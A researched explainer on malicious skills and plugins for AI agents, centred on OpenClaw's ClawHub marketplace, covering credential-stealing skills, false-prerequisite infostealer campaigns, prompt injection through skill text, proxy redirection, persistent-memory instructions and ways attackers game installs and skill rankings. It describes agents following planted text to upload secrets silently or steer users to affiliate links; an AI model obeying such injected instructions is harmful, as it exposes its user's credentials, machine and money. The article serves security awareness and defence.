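# Malicious agent skills and plugins: credential theft, verification, and the tools agents built in response

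## What skills and plugins are and how an agent installs them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions for its user, such as running commands, editing files, browsing the web and sending messages. Much of what an agent can do comes from add-ons. A skill is a folder that the agent loads to do one kind of task. It contains written instructions in a file called SKILL.md, and often scripts. A plugin is an installable bundle that may contain skills, commands, hooks (code that runs in response to an event) and connections to outside tools. People, companies and agent accounts publish skills and plugins on marketplaces, which are public catalogues from which users install them. An installed skill works with its user's access. Since January 2026, attackers have published skills that steal credentials such as API keys, passwords, session tokens and cryptocurrency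 wallet keys.

Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 in Claude Code, its coding agent, and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted the format, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex. The same skill folder can therefore work in many agents.

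OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant built by Peter Steinberger. Users talk to it through ordinary messaging apps. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, wrote on 30 January that it was two months old, was already on its third name, after Clawdbot and Moltbot, and had over 114,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. Moltbook is a social network where agents post and humans can watch. Its front page showed 32,912 agents that day. ClawHub is OpenClaw's public marketplace. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, reported that it had 33,399 skill listings in March 2026, 65,175 in June and 68,096 in mid-July.

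Other catalogues are larger. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 98,380 skills collected in January 2026 from two community sites that index public GitHub repositories for users of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. The Hugging Face dataset *skills 2m* has about 2.12 million rows for skill files on GitHub up to July 2026, though some may be copies of the same skill.

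### What the folder holds

Agent Skills' *Specification* defines SKILL.md as a short block of structured fields, called the frontmatter, followed by free text. The only required fields are a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024 characters that covers what the skill does and when to use it. Authors may add a licence, compatibility notes, other metadata and a list of tools that the agent may run without further approval. Optional subfolders hold scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates and images.

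Most skills are only text. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, examined 67,453 ClawHub skills at the end of May 2026. About 20% bundled any file besides SKILL.md, and about 10% included code files.

Steinberger's own weather skill is of the common kind. (It is not the skill that posed as a weather tool and stole credentials.) Its folder has one file and no code, so the agent has to make the web requests itself. The file, *Weather*, lists two free forecast services, wttr.in and Open-Meteo, neither of which needs an API key. It also gives sample requests, explains the format codes for temperature, wind and so on, and includes a few tips, such as using an airport code in place of a city.

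### One weather skill from publication to use

**Publication.** The publisher uploads the folder to ClawHub from an authenticated account. ClawHub then creates an immutable version record, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, so any later change needs a new version. Anyone may publish, subject to upload gates, automated checks, user reports and moderators' decisions. In May, according to Koc and colleagues, the automated checks used a static analyser to look for dangerous patterns in code and text, VirusTotal to run about seventy antivirus engines and reputation services, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector to assess what the instructions would have an agent do. A language model then weighed the results together with the skill's metadata and returned a single verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.

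VirusTotal and OpenClaw's own review both rated the weather skill benign. OpenClaw's review found a small mismatch. The skill file lists curl, a standard program for making web requests, as a requirement, while the marketplace record lists no requirements.

Security review differs between catalogues. Li and colleagues write that the major marketplaces don't require it. This is true of the two indexes Liu and colleagues crawled, which gather skills from GitHub without vetting them, but ClawHub's current documentation contradicts the claim.

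Hashes and signatures can also link the copy a user receives to the version the publisher uploaded. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so a user who knows the correct hash can tell whether a copy is exact. But anyone can compute a new hash for an altered file, so a hash alone does not identify the author. A signature is made with the signer's private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and that it is unaltered. Neither a hash nor a signature shows whether the file is safe, since a thief can sign a malicious skill too. In May 2026, signing was still only a proposal at ClawHub.

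**Discovery.** A user finds the skill by searching ClawHub's site or using OpenClaw's command line, and is responsible for checking it at this stage. The listing page shows the publisher, files, version, scan results and measures of popularity. Steinberger's *Weather* listing had about 129,000 downloads and 3,400 current installs in the later of two undated copies. Few listings get that much attention. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of the June listings had neither a star nor a comment, while the most popular tenth accounted for 46.93% of all downloads. Stars are also weak evidence, because a user can give one without opening the file.

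OpenClaw installs a skill with one command that names the publisher and the skill. Before downloading the skill's folder, it looks up ClawHub's trust record for the release. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, it refuses releases that ClawHub has marked malicious or blocked, and it requires a review and an explicit acknowledgement for risky ones. Official publishers bypass this prompt. The folder then goes into the skills directory of one agent's workspace or, if the user prefers, one shared by every agent on the machine. The same command also accepts a Git repository or a local folder. For those, the documentation describes no ClawHub verdict, only the requirement that SKILL.md be at the top level.

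When a session starts, OpenClaw filters the installed skills by operating system and by the programs and settings each one requires. For the weather skill, it checks that curl is present. This filter tests whether a skill can work, not whether it is safe. OpenClaw then adds the name, description and file location of each skill that passes to the system prompt, which the model reads before any request. By the format's own estimate, this takes about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. The body of the file stays on disk.

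If the user now asks whether it will rain in London, the model compares the request with the descriptions, chooses the weather skill and reads the whole file into its context window, the text it can process at one time. The model bases this choice on a description that the publisher wrote, and Li and colleagues point out that no mechanism verifies that the skill's instructions match it.

**Running.** The model fills London into the web request pattern from the file, and OpenClaw runs the request. The forecast service returns a line of text, which the model turns into an answer. By default, no person approves the command. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes the product as a personal assistant for one trusted operator, in which commands run on the host machine without prompts. Sandboxing, which would confine commands to an isolated environment, is also off by default. A bundled script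 would run in the same way, but the model would receive only its output, because the script's source code never enters the context window.

### Plugins and tool servers

Plugins are distributed through the same marketplace but extend the host program. A plugin can include its own skills, which load when the user enables the plugin. For example, OpenClaw's browser plugin includes a skill on controlling a browser through several steps. The commercial *RADAAR* plugin on ClawHub gives an agent 94 tools for managing social media accounts. It forwards every call to the vendor's server, and the user stores the RADAAR API key in OpenClaw's configuration file.

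That server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools that dates from November 2024. An MCP server is a separate program that offers a list of operations with defined parameters. The agent sends it a request and receives a result. A skill's text instead enters the model's context, and the agent runs the skill's commands and scripts as its own actions, so the skill has no process of its own.

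The separation that MCP provides can be weak. Liu and colleagues describe MCP code as running on separately administered servers, but Li and colleagues note that a server may also run on the user's machine with the user's access. A server also describes its tools in natural language, which a model may treat as instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT Plugins of 2023 and 2024 were more restricted than the systems that followed. They ran entirely on the provider's servers, could perform only declared operations, and went through review before publication.

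### Ambient authority

The weather skill needs no credentials, but it could reach many because of ambient authority. This means that an installed skill can use everything its host program can, without separate permission for each item. Operating systems mostly grant access by user account, so a program that the user starts can read the user's files, and so can any program it starts in turn. OpenClaw runs under a user account, and any commands it runs because of a skill have that account's access. The operating system cannot distinguish a command the user wanted from one a skill file suggested.

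Credentials are stored in predictable places. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists those its own agent uses, including a main configuration file that may include access tokens, a folder with login data for channels such as WhatsApp, databases with the credentials for model providers and MCP servers, and transcripts of past sessions, into which users may have pasted secrets. Other keys are in environment variables, which are named values available to a running program and often loaded from a text file called .env. Anyone who controls a browser that is signed in to an email account can act as the account's owner without a password. For agents shared within a company, OpenClaw advises using a dedicated machine or container and warns against signing that machine or container in to personal Apple or Google accounts, browser profiles or password managers.

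A key that a user sets for one skill is not confined to that skill. OpenClaw places the key in the host process's environment at the start of an agent run and restores the original environment when the run ends. During the run, a key meant for an image generator is present in the same process that handles the weather request.

Li and colleagues express the problem in set notation. Let *A* be all the actions the agent can take, such as file operations, network calls and starting programs, and let *Dᵢ* be the actions that skill *i* declares in its description and optional fields. The user approves *Dᵢ*, but the skill receives all of *A*, including the undeclared actions *A* \ *Dᵢ*, in this session and all later ones. For the weather skill, *Dᵢ* consists of web requests to two forecast services and perhaps saving an image, while *A* \ *Dᵢ* includes reading the configuration file and sending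 it somewhere.

The tool list in the frontmatter does not close this gap. The specification marks the field as experimental and defines it as a list of tools approved in advance, which does not ban the others. Claude Code checks the list when authorising tools, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read it. The size of *A* also depends on the host. The same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API and with the user's full rights in Claude Code, which now offers optional file and network isolation.

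### What is new compared with npm and browser extensions

Older software catalogues have had similar problems. On npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, a package can run code with the developer's privileges during installation, and attackers have long exploited this. Browsers enforce permissions on extensions, but thousands of extensions have still covertly sent out users' data. Liu and colleagues say skills differ from these earlier systems in that they start with the user's full privileges and an attack can consist of plain language. The difference in privileges applies to browser extensions but hardly to npm, since its packages can also run with the developer's privileges.

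The use of ordinary language as instructions is new. A code library does nothing until a program calls it. The weather skill contains no code, but it still produces network traffic because the agent follows the text. If another sentence in the file directed the agent to the user's private documents, the folder would still contain no code for an antivirus engine to inspect.

A related problem is prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text that it was only meant to read, such as a command hidden in a web page that the user wanted summarised. OpenClaw's *Security* concedes that guardrails in the system prompt do not solve it. Database programmers dealt with a comparable weakness by sending the query and the user's values through separate channels, so that a value can never become part of the command. Li and colleagues observe that a skill file has no such division. Its instructions and data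 are text in one document, and the model processes them identically. The agent also cannot ignore the instructions in a skill, since following them is the purpose of installing it.

Agents join Moltbook by installing a skill. A user sends an agent a link to a skill file on the site, and the agent reads it, installs it and registers an account. The file also directs the agent to fetch another file from the site at intervals of at least four hours and follow the instructions in it. Willison said users had to hope that the site's owner never turns on them and that nobody breaks into the site.

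## How a malicious skill takes credentials

### The weather skill

The simplest theft needs only a short script. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a Moltbook post from 30 January 2026 that describes one example. According to the post, an agent called Rufio scanned all 286 skills on ClawdHub (ClawHub's first name) and found one credential stealer. Rufio used YARA rules, which are text or byte patterns for finding files that resemble known malware. The malicious skill posed as a weather tool, read the .env file where OpenClaw users keep API keys, and sent the contents to a web address.

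Two security companies soon described a skill that fits this account, a weather tool named rankaj. Koi (2026) found it in its own audit of ClawHub, and VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) explains how it works. The skill fetches a forecast from Open-Meteo, but its script also opens the key file, adds the contents to the weather data and posts both to a public service that developers use to inspect web requests. The user sees a forecast, and the traffic looks like an ordinary API call. The script can read the key file without exploiting a flaw in OpenClaw, because ambient authority already gives it access.

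On 17 February a copy of the skill failed three audits on skills.sh, another marketplace. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *weather-data-fetcher* (2026) gives the same destination address that Koi had published. Snyk's *weather-data-fetcher* (2026) describes "deliberate data exfiltration". Socket's *weather-data-fetcher* (2026) classes the script as malware with 90% confidence but leaves open that it was test code. Socket also notes that the script prints the key file's contents as well as sending them, which is unusual for malware meant to stay hidden. But *weather-data-fetcher* on ClawKit, an unofficial skill directory, shows a safety rating of 5/5, as does ClawKit's listing for a skill of the same name from a second account.

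The skill's existence and behaviour are therefore well confirmed, but Rufio's scan is not. The AI Times' *Credential Stealer Found Hidden in ClawdHub Skill Library* (2026) appeared on the same day as the Moltbook post and relies on it, and none of the security firms mentions Rufio. The figure of 286 skills is also hard to reconcile with the 2,857 that Koi counted at about the start of February, unless the scan was partial or some weeks old. The weather skill was not the only malicious one by then either, since OpenSourceMalware dates four others to 27–29 January. The number of victims is unknown. The AI Times' figure of 126 compromised agents is hypothetical, calculated by assuming that a tenth of the 1,261 agents then registered on Moltbook had installed a malicious skill that seemed popular.

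### False prerequisites and infostealers

The weather skill took one file, but an infostealer collects passwords, tokens and wallet files from all over a computer. A campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc used skills to get people to install one. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with the help of his own OpenClaw agent and checked every finding himself. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them from ClawHavoc.

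A ClawHavoc skill offers something attractive, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a video summariser, and has professional-looking documentation. In a section headed "Prerequisites", the attackers claim that the skill will not work until the user installs a helper program. Windows users get a trojan that records keystrokes, inside a password-protected archive that automated scanners cannot open. Mac users get a link to a page with a command to paste into the Terminal. The command contains encoded instructions that fetch a script from the attackers' server, and that script fetches and runs Atomic Stealer.

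Koi reports that criminals rent Atomic Stealer on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. The malware takes the passwords in the Mac's keychain, data from the main browsers, the files of more than 60 cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram sessions, SSH keys (which log a user in to remote machines), command histories and personal documents. Most of this data is unrelated to the agent. Deleting the skill afterwards does little, because the stealer is a separate program and has probably already sent the data.

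The skill folder contains almost nothing to detect. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examined a "Yahoo Finance" skill from this campaign. No antivirus engine flagged the folder, while 16 flagged the Mac program at the end of the chain. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found that another such skill, also posing as a Yahoo Finance tool, had no financial function and served only to make the agent pass the installation instructions to the user. In a later variant that OpenSourceMalware describes, the only trace of the attack in the skill is one line telling the user to download a tool from an outside site.

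Accounts differ on who runs the installer. Koi describes users pasting the command, while *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026) describes an agent that treats the prerequisite as ordinary guidance and carries it out. Both are possible, and the second is easy to miss because OpenClaw runs commands without approval by default. Nobody has published figures on how often each happened.

The published counts for ClawHavoc also differ, partly because they measure different things. Koi counted 335 skills that it grouped into one campaign because they shared tactics. As of 2 February, VirusTotal had counted 314 skills from one account, hightower6eu, and the number was still rising. The two sets overlap, since both companies list the same hashes for the Windows and Mac malware. Which skills belong to the campaign is also a matter of judgement. Koi counts three skills with a fake authentication tool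 separately, although their Mac version fetched its malware from the same server.

Later totals are higher. Li and colleagues report that the security group Antiy CERT had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, 677 of them to a single account. Koi's total on 16 February was 824, out of more than 10,700 skills. This total is lower despite being later, which suggests that the two groups also differ in what they count. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills, judged 49 likely to be malicious.

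The larger counts all come from security firms, most of which sell protection against such attacks. In an academic study, Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from 50 ClawHub accounts, and two researchers reviewed each one. A false prerequisite appeared in 607 of them (86.3%), and two accounts had published 569. Only 33 mainly stole credentials directly, as the weather skill did. These shares describe the known campaigns better than the marketplace, because the researchers started with skills that others had already reported and used their accounts and topics to find more.

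In another search, described in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) found a different mix of methods. They scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces for suspicious instructions and confirmed by hand that 131 were malicious. Of these, 49 were barely disguised, and the researchers suspect that people uploaded them for testing. The other 82 posed as benign tools, including 35 that stole credentials and other secrets directly and 34 that installed malware. The true proportions are uncertain, but both studies found skills using each method.

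Public exposure did not end the campaign. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked. Two of them, which Unit 42 dates to 17 May, posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and used the same false prerequisite with a new server and a different infostealer. The third, omnicogg, delivered Atomic Stealer from one of the original ClawHavoc servers. Its file included 22 MB of filler, and many scanners skip files that large. Another firm, JFrog, had disclosed omnicogg in March, yet users could still download it in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. (Palo Alto Networks also sells Koi's security product, so the two firms are not commercially independent.)

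### Instructions that make the agent hand over secrets

A skill can also direct the agent to collect the credentials. Etteib and colleagues describe one disguised as a tool for preparing software for deployment. It has the agent search the project folder for every type of file that usually holds secrets, bundle them and upload them to "team shared storage". According to its description, the whole process runs without intermediate approval. A developer might welcome that in a deployment tool, but here it removes the chance for someone to notice where the files are going.

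Researchers at the security company Alice found a similar skill described as a backup tool for a user's keys. Its instructions direct the agent to run the upload in the background with no visible output, and its script finds key files and sends them out one by one. A backup tool is supposed to copy keys elsewhere, so the theft differs from the advertised backup mainly in who controls the destination.

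Guo and colleagues explain why an agent might follow a malicious skill's instructions. The agent reads the skill while working on a task for the user, so an attacker can present each harmful action as a step in that task. For example, the skill can describe reading credentials as setting up authentication, and collecting files as synchronising context.

A skill's instructions can also take effect long after the agent reads them. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes a test scenario in which a skill's first-time setup tells the agent to save a short "operational preference" in its persistent memory. Whenever the user later asks about configuration, the agent is supposed to show the real credentials instead of masked ones. The user may have forgotten the skill by then.

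Some skills expose secrets this way through bad design, not malice. Snyk examined an email skill that has the agent give the user an inbox link containing the secret key. The key stays in the chat history, where anyone who later reads the history or hijacks the agent can find it. The remedy is to keep the key out of the model's context.

The shopping skill buy-anything is harder to classify. *ClawdPwned* lists it as likely malicious because it collects full card details and makes purchases by itself. A shopping tool may need card details, though, so the classification should depend on where the skill sends them and whether the user approved the purchase. A LinkedIn skill in the same audit is a clearer case because it collected passwords and two-factor secrets and used obfuscated installers.

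Theft by text alone seems to be rare. Guo and colleagues found almost no prompt injection among their 703 skills. But they found that detectors perform worst on these attacks, so some cases may have gone undetected.

### Settings that redirect traffic

A malicious skill can steal credentials without reading any files by sending the agent's requests through a server the thief controls. Etteib and colleagues found a stock-analysis skill in which one configuration line sends every request through a proxy, a server that relays traffic. The proxy's address and login details are written into the skill. They warn that whoever runs the proxy can watch the queries, collect any session tokens that pass through and alter the replies.

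The proxy's operator can read and change everything sent over an unencrypted connection. Over HTTPS, which encrypts most web traffic, the operator would normally see which sites the agent contacts but could not read the tokens unless the agent also accepted false certificates.

Encryption gives no protection when the setting changes which server receives the data. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) reported such a flaw in Claude Code. The source was again a folder from a stranger, in this case a code repository rather than a skill. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), a settings file in the repository could replace the address of Anthropic's server with an attacker's. Claude Code read the file as soon as the user opened the repository, and it sent requests that could expose the user's API key before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaw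 in version 2.0.65.

Backslash Security points out that a victim would notice little if the server address were changed. The program still attaches the credential as usual, the attacker's server can reply as the real one would, and nothing on the screen shows which server answered.

### Acting through the agent's own access

An attacker doesn't need to copy a key if the agent will use it on the attacker's behalf. Unit 42 notes that a malicious skill can take unauthorised actions through the agent's logged-in sessions. The last two of the five skills it describes made money without taking any credential.

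The letssendit skill recruited agents into a cryptocurrency scheme. Each agent followed the skill's instructions and sent SOL to the operator's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, the operator bought a new token called SENDIT at the lowest price, before allocating any to them. The token then went on public sale, where outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand, and the operator could sell to them at a profit. The agents' wallet keys never left their machines. Unit 42 calls the scheme fraudulent but gives no total for the losses.

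The other skill, money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time it ran, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and told the agent to always use the list's referral links, which carried affiliate tracking. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without updating the skill. Unit 42 groups the two cases together, but money-radar needed no login. It exploited the user's trust in the agent's advice, so it is closer to hidden advertising than to credential misuse.

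Someone who has installed a skill like letssendit needs to remove it before changing their keys. Otherwise, the agent would use the new keys for the same purpose.

A skill can also add a credential instead of taking one. VirusTotal found another weather skill, evilweather, which it regards as a proof of concept. The skill shows a real forecast and then adds the attacker's SSH key to the machine's list of accepted keys. If the machine accepts remote logins and the attacker can reach it, the attacker can log in later without the agent. One of the two backdoored skills in Koi's audit had more than 460 lines of working code for a prediction market and a hidden function that opened a remote command session, which an attacker could use to look for credentials by hand.

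### Careless leaks and deliberate theft

Attackers are not the main reason that skills expose credentials, according to the largest study of the question. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, define a leak as the exposure of a credential to any recipient or channel that the skill's stated function neither declares nor requires. This covers both theft and accidents. (Liu and colleagues' earlier study, which confirmed 157 malicious skills, looked only at deliberate attacks.)

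Chen and colleagues took a snapshot of 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP on 12 February 2026 and drew a random sample of 17,022. They first searched the text for a credential near a verb such as "send" or "store", or for language typical of prompt injection or social engineering, and the code for credentials that reached a function that sends data over the network, prints it or writes it to a file. This left 3,156 candidates.

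The researchers then ran each candidate with Claude Code in a sandbox containing fake credentials. Each skill had its own marked set, so they could trace any leak to its source. They ran each skill three times on its advertised task, and three times with a hostile instruction (for example, to output the API key) hidden in a web page or other material that the skill would process. They sent a skill to human review if they found a suspicious exposure in at least two normal runs or at least one hostile run, and 1,427 skills met that threshold. Three of the researchers then compared what each of these skills did with its advertised function.

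| Result in the sandbox | Skills | Legitimate use | Careless leak | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly in hostile runs (*B* ≤ 1, *A* ≥ 1) | 237 | 0 | 237 | 0 |
| In both kinds of run (*B* ≥ 2, *A* ≥ 1) | 91 | 0 | 19 | 72 |
| Only in normal runs (*B* ≥ 2, *A* = 0) | 1,099 | 907 | 181 | 11 |
| Total | 1,427 | 907 | 437 | 83 |

The 907 legitimate cases show why the human review was necessary. On the network, a skill that sends a user's key to the service that issued it looks much like a skill that steals the key. The difference is whether the skill declared the transfer and needed it.

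The test found that 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials. About one skill in 40 leaked them through carelessness, and about one in 200 was malicious. The malicious share may be an underestimate, since each run lasted at most two minutes and some code may wait for a condition that the test never met. The sample also comes from a single marketplace.

The 83 malicious skills resemble those in the other studies. Of these, 55 contained code that gives an attacker remote control, and 16 used methods such as stealing SSH keys or tricking the user into giving up a password. One unusual skill, twitter-openclaw-2, hid a script in its logo. If the agent displayed the image in a web view, the script copied cookies and other browser storage and sent them away.

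Of the 1,371 separate issues in the careless skills, 1,007 (73.5%) were credentials in printed output or similar messages. Programmers often print a value, such as a login token, while debugging and then forget to remove the line of code. In an ordinary program, the token appears on the programmer's own screen. In an agent, printed output goes into the model's context window, so the model can repeat the token in an answer. One skill for Google Workspace printed both of the user's access tokens, and Chen and colleagues used an indirect prompt injection in the sandbox to confirm that the tokens could leak.

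To steal a token that a skill has printed, someone still has to get it out of the agent's context or logs. Chen and colleagues describe 466 of the 520 skills as exploitable, but this figure counts leaks of fake credentials in a sandbox and doesn't measure how many real users lost anything. They recommend that host programs remove recognisable credentials from output before the model receives it.

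Another 249 issues, in 107 skills, were real credentials that developers had written into the published files. About 72% of these had signs of AI assistance in the project's history. Chen and colleagues suggest that coding assistants spread the habit. However, they do not say how common such signs are among skills without leaks, so the figure cannot show that AI made the problem worse.

Many developers removed the credentials after the researchers notified them, though the paper is unclear about how complete the clean-up was. It reports that developers fixed 91.6% of the hard-coded cases, but elsewhere implies that all 107 repositories had removed theirs. The same secrets remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of a code repository. A deletion in the original does not reach a fork unless the fork's owner brings in the change, so the developer also has to revoke the credential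 with the service that issued it, which makes every copy useless.

Malicious code spreads through copies in the same way, and there is no key to revoke. After a report about bybit-trading, a skill that fetched malware from a ClawHavoc server, maintainers banned its publisher and found four remaining forks by searching for its name. Chen and colleagues traced one such payload to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 different skill names. The AI Times reported on 30 January that the weather skill was gone from ClawdHub, but the copy that failed the skills.sh audits was still circulating in mid-February, and Chen and colleagues cite another copy in a GitHub collection of skills.

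## How attackers get people and agents to install a malicious skill

A malicious skill can't steal anything until a user or an agent picks it from the thousands in a marketplace. In 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher who built a demonstration attack on ClawdHub, compared the site to a mobile app store. People expect an app store to check what it sells, and Somalkar and Regalado (2026) note in *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook*, a report by the security company Straiker, that users often assume ClawHub does too.

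The antivirus company ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the number ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026. Catalogues also grew quickly (ClawHub's listings nearly doubled between March and June), so the share of malicious skills probably rose less than the count.

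### Names that imitate official tools

One attacker imitated ClawHub's command-line program for managing skills. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill named clawhub, published by the account zaycv, that promised faster publishing through "advanced caching and compression". Snyk thinks the attacker was targeting developers who were tired of slow tools and would accept an extra installation step without much thought. That step was a false prerequisite like those in ClawHavoc. The Mac version fetched its malware from a server that Unit 42 links to Atomic Stealer, so the skill was probably part of the same wave of attacks.

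Snyk found the skill on 2 February 2026, when its listing showed 7,743 downloads. The listing disappeared the next day. Later that day Snyk found that the attacker had republished the skill as clawdhub1, which soon had nearly 100 installations. These figures are not counts of infected computers, because the malware arrives only when someone carries out the prerequisite.

The two names imitate the marketplace's current and original names. Other names borrow from AI companies. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, reported a malicious skill called DeepSeek-Claw, which combines OpenClaw's name with that of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. The account behind a skill is a better clue than its name. Snyk treats it as a warning sign when a new user with no history publishes a critical system tool.

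Some attackers rely on quantity instead. Unit 42 describes an account that put the same payload into most of its skills to get as many installations as possible before anyone noticed.

### Look-alike repositories

On 26 November 2026, the security company AIR reported a campaign it calls TrojanPony, which copies popular skills and plugins for Claude Code and other coding agents. According to Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, the attacker had been publishing "improved" versions of add-ons such as ponytail, agents-council and andrej-karpathy-skills on GitHub since July. The copies did what the originals did, which made them harder to spot, but they also installed a Windows trojan called MopsStealer.

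Each copy includes the genuine updater for Notepad++, a text editor, under a different file name. The updater has a valid signature, but it loads a malicious code library that the attacker placed in the same folder, and the signature doesn't cover that library. The library makes Microsoft Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus program, ignore certain folders, and then installs the trojan. The trojan downloads further modules, including one that steals credentials. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) adds that the fake ponytail starts this process during installation, while the fake agents-council starts it every time the agent calls the council function.

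AIR counted 487 public repositories with the malware on 26 November, but not all of them contain skills. *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists 413 surviving forks of the malicious skills, 51 repositories connected with a fake PC version of the game GTA VI, 20 legitimate repositories that the attacker had broken into, and three fake AI desktop apps. The account that first published the skills no longer exists, but the forks keep them available.

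On 7 December, Baskin (2026) reported a much larger figure in *Over 3,500 GitHub Repositories Distribute Mops Stealer Through Fake Software Downloads*, written for the security company Socket. The figure covers fake software downloads in general, so it is not a count of fake skills.

Zahn found one fake ponytail skill still listed on skills.sh on 29 November. It had passed audits by Gen Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk, the same three services that had given the weather skill failing results in February. Passing the audits may have made the fake more convincing than if it had never been audited.

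A skill's files are a better clue. ThreatRoundup warns against any skill that includes .exe files (Windows programs) or .dll files (Windows code libraries). These should stand out, since few ClawHub skills include any code. Zahn advises installing skills only from the original author's repository. Anyone who has run one of the fakes should reinstall Windows and use a clean device to change every credential that was on the computer.

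### Faked popularity

Users who can't judge a skill's code may rely on its apparent popularity, which attackers can fake. Five of the malicious repositories in the TrojanPony campaign had 2,482 stars between them, and IT之家 reports that the researchers suspect the count was artificially inflated. According to ThreatRoundup, 50 bots forked the fake GTA VI repository.

Attackers can fake reviews too. Check Point Research's *From Stars to Upvotes* describes a campaign that used ordinary software, not skills, to spread malware that hijacks the clipboard to steal cryptocurrency. Its projects on GitHub and the software site SourceForge had many stars, forks, ratings and downloads, which Check Point thinks came from networks of fake accounts. A YouTube channel with AI-generated narrators promoted the same tools. Some of the malware had favourable votes and "safe" comments on VirusTotal, where a cautious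 user might check it.

Publishers can also inflate download counts with automated requests if a marketplace counts anonymous downloads and relies on information supplied by the downloader to tell visitors apart. Snyk's figure of 7,743 downloads for the fake clawhub skill could therefore overstate how many people chose it.

A prominently placed skill attracts people who weren't looking for a particular one. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenSourceMalware had found 14 fake cryptocurrency skills that attackers uploaded to ClawHub within days, and that one of them reached the front page.

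### Name confusion between catalogues

A user can ask for the right skill and still receive an attacker's. Many users get skills from several sources, such as a company catalogue, a public marketplace and the project folder they have open. An installer that receives only a name needs rules for which source to try first and what to do if the name isn't there. Some installers search an index of skills and, if they find nothing, try a general package registry such as npm or PyPI, the main Python registry, without warning the user.

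Suppose a company keeps a skill called team-weather in its own catalogue, and a new employee's installer isn't set up to use that catalogue. The installer finds no team-weather in the public skill index, so it tries npm. If an attacker has registered the name there, the employee gets the attacker's package and sees no error. The risk is greater if the installer also moves on when it finds the name but not the requested version. An attacker can then target a skill that the first index already lists, by publishing a higher version under the same name elsewhere.

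Security researcher Alex Birsan documented a weakness called dependency confusion in package managers in 2021. The concern that skills have the same weakness is based on how installers look up names, not on a documented theft.

A language model that writes a skill's setup script may include the name of a package that doesn't exist. Attackers can also watch for the fake names that models tend to generate and register them in advance, a practice called slopsquatting.

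An installer can prevent the confusion by stopping when it doesn't find a name, or by tying each name to one source. OpenClaw's install command includes the publisher, which makes it less ambiguous than a bare name. But a skill may install its own packages from npm or PyPI, where the same problem can arise.

### The agent as the customer

An agent can search for and install a skill as part of a task, and its user may never see the alternatives. The attacker then has to get a language model, rather than a person, to choose the malicious skill.

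Island's *AgentBaiting* describes a campaign of about 800 fake skills and MCP servers. An agent looking for a new capability can find one of the campaign's repositories, treat the attacker's README file as genuine documentation and pass its installation instructions to the user. Those instructions lead to StealC, an infostealer. The user still has to follow them, but they now come from an assistant the user trusts. In Island's tests, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all surfaced malicious repositories without being given a link.

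In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) measured how much a skill file's wording can affect which skills agents find and choose. They took 100 real skills from ClawHub, the top 20 in each of five categories (email, travel, tax, health and prompts), and changed only the text of SKILL.md. They published none of the malicious versions.

**Discovery.** In the first test, the researchers tried to raise skills' rankings in marketplace searches. Many marketplaces use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and rank a skill higher the closer its embedding is to that of the search. The researchers added a 20-token trigger to each file, about 1% of the average length. A small language model proposed wordings, and their program kept those that brought the file's embedding closest to that of a target search such as "travel". This method requires the search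 scores but not access to the embedding model.

With an OpenAI embedding model, the altered file scored higher than the original in 86.14% of cases, and scores rose by 16.4% on average. The researchers also ranked each altered skill against the 20 skills in its category. The table compares the results with the average for unaltered skills. For example, half of the unaltered skills would rank in the top ten, since each category has 20.

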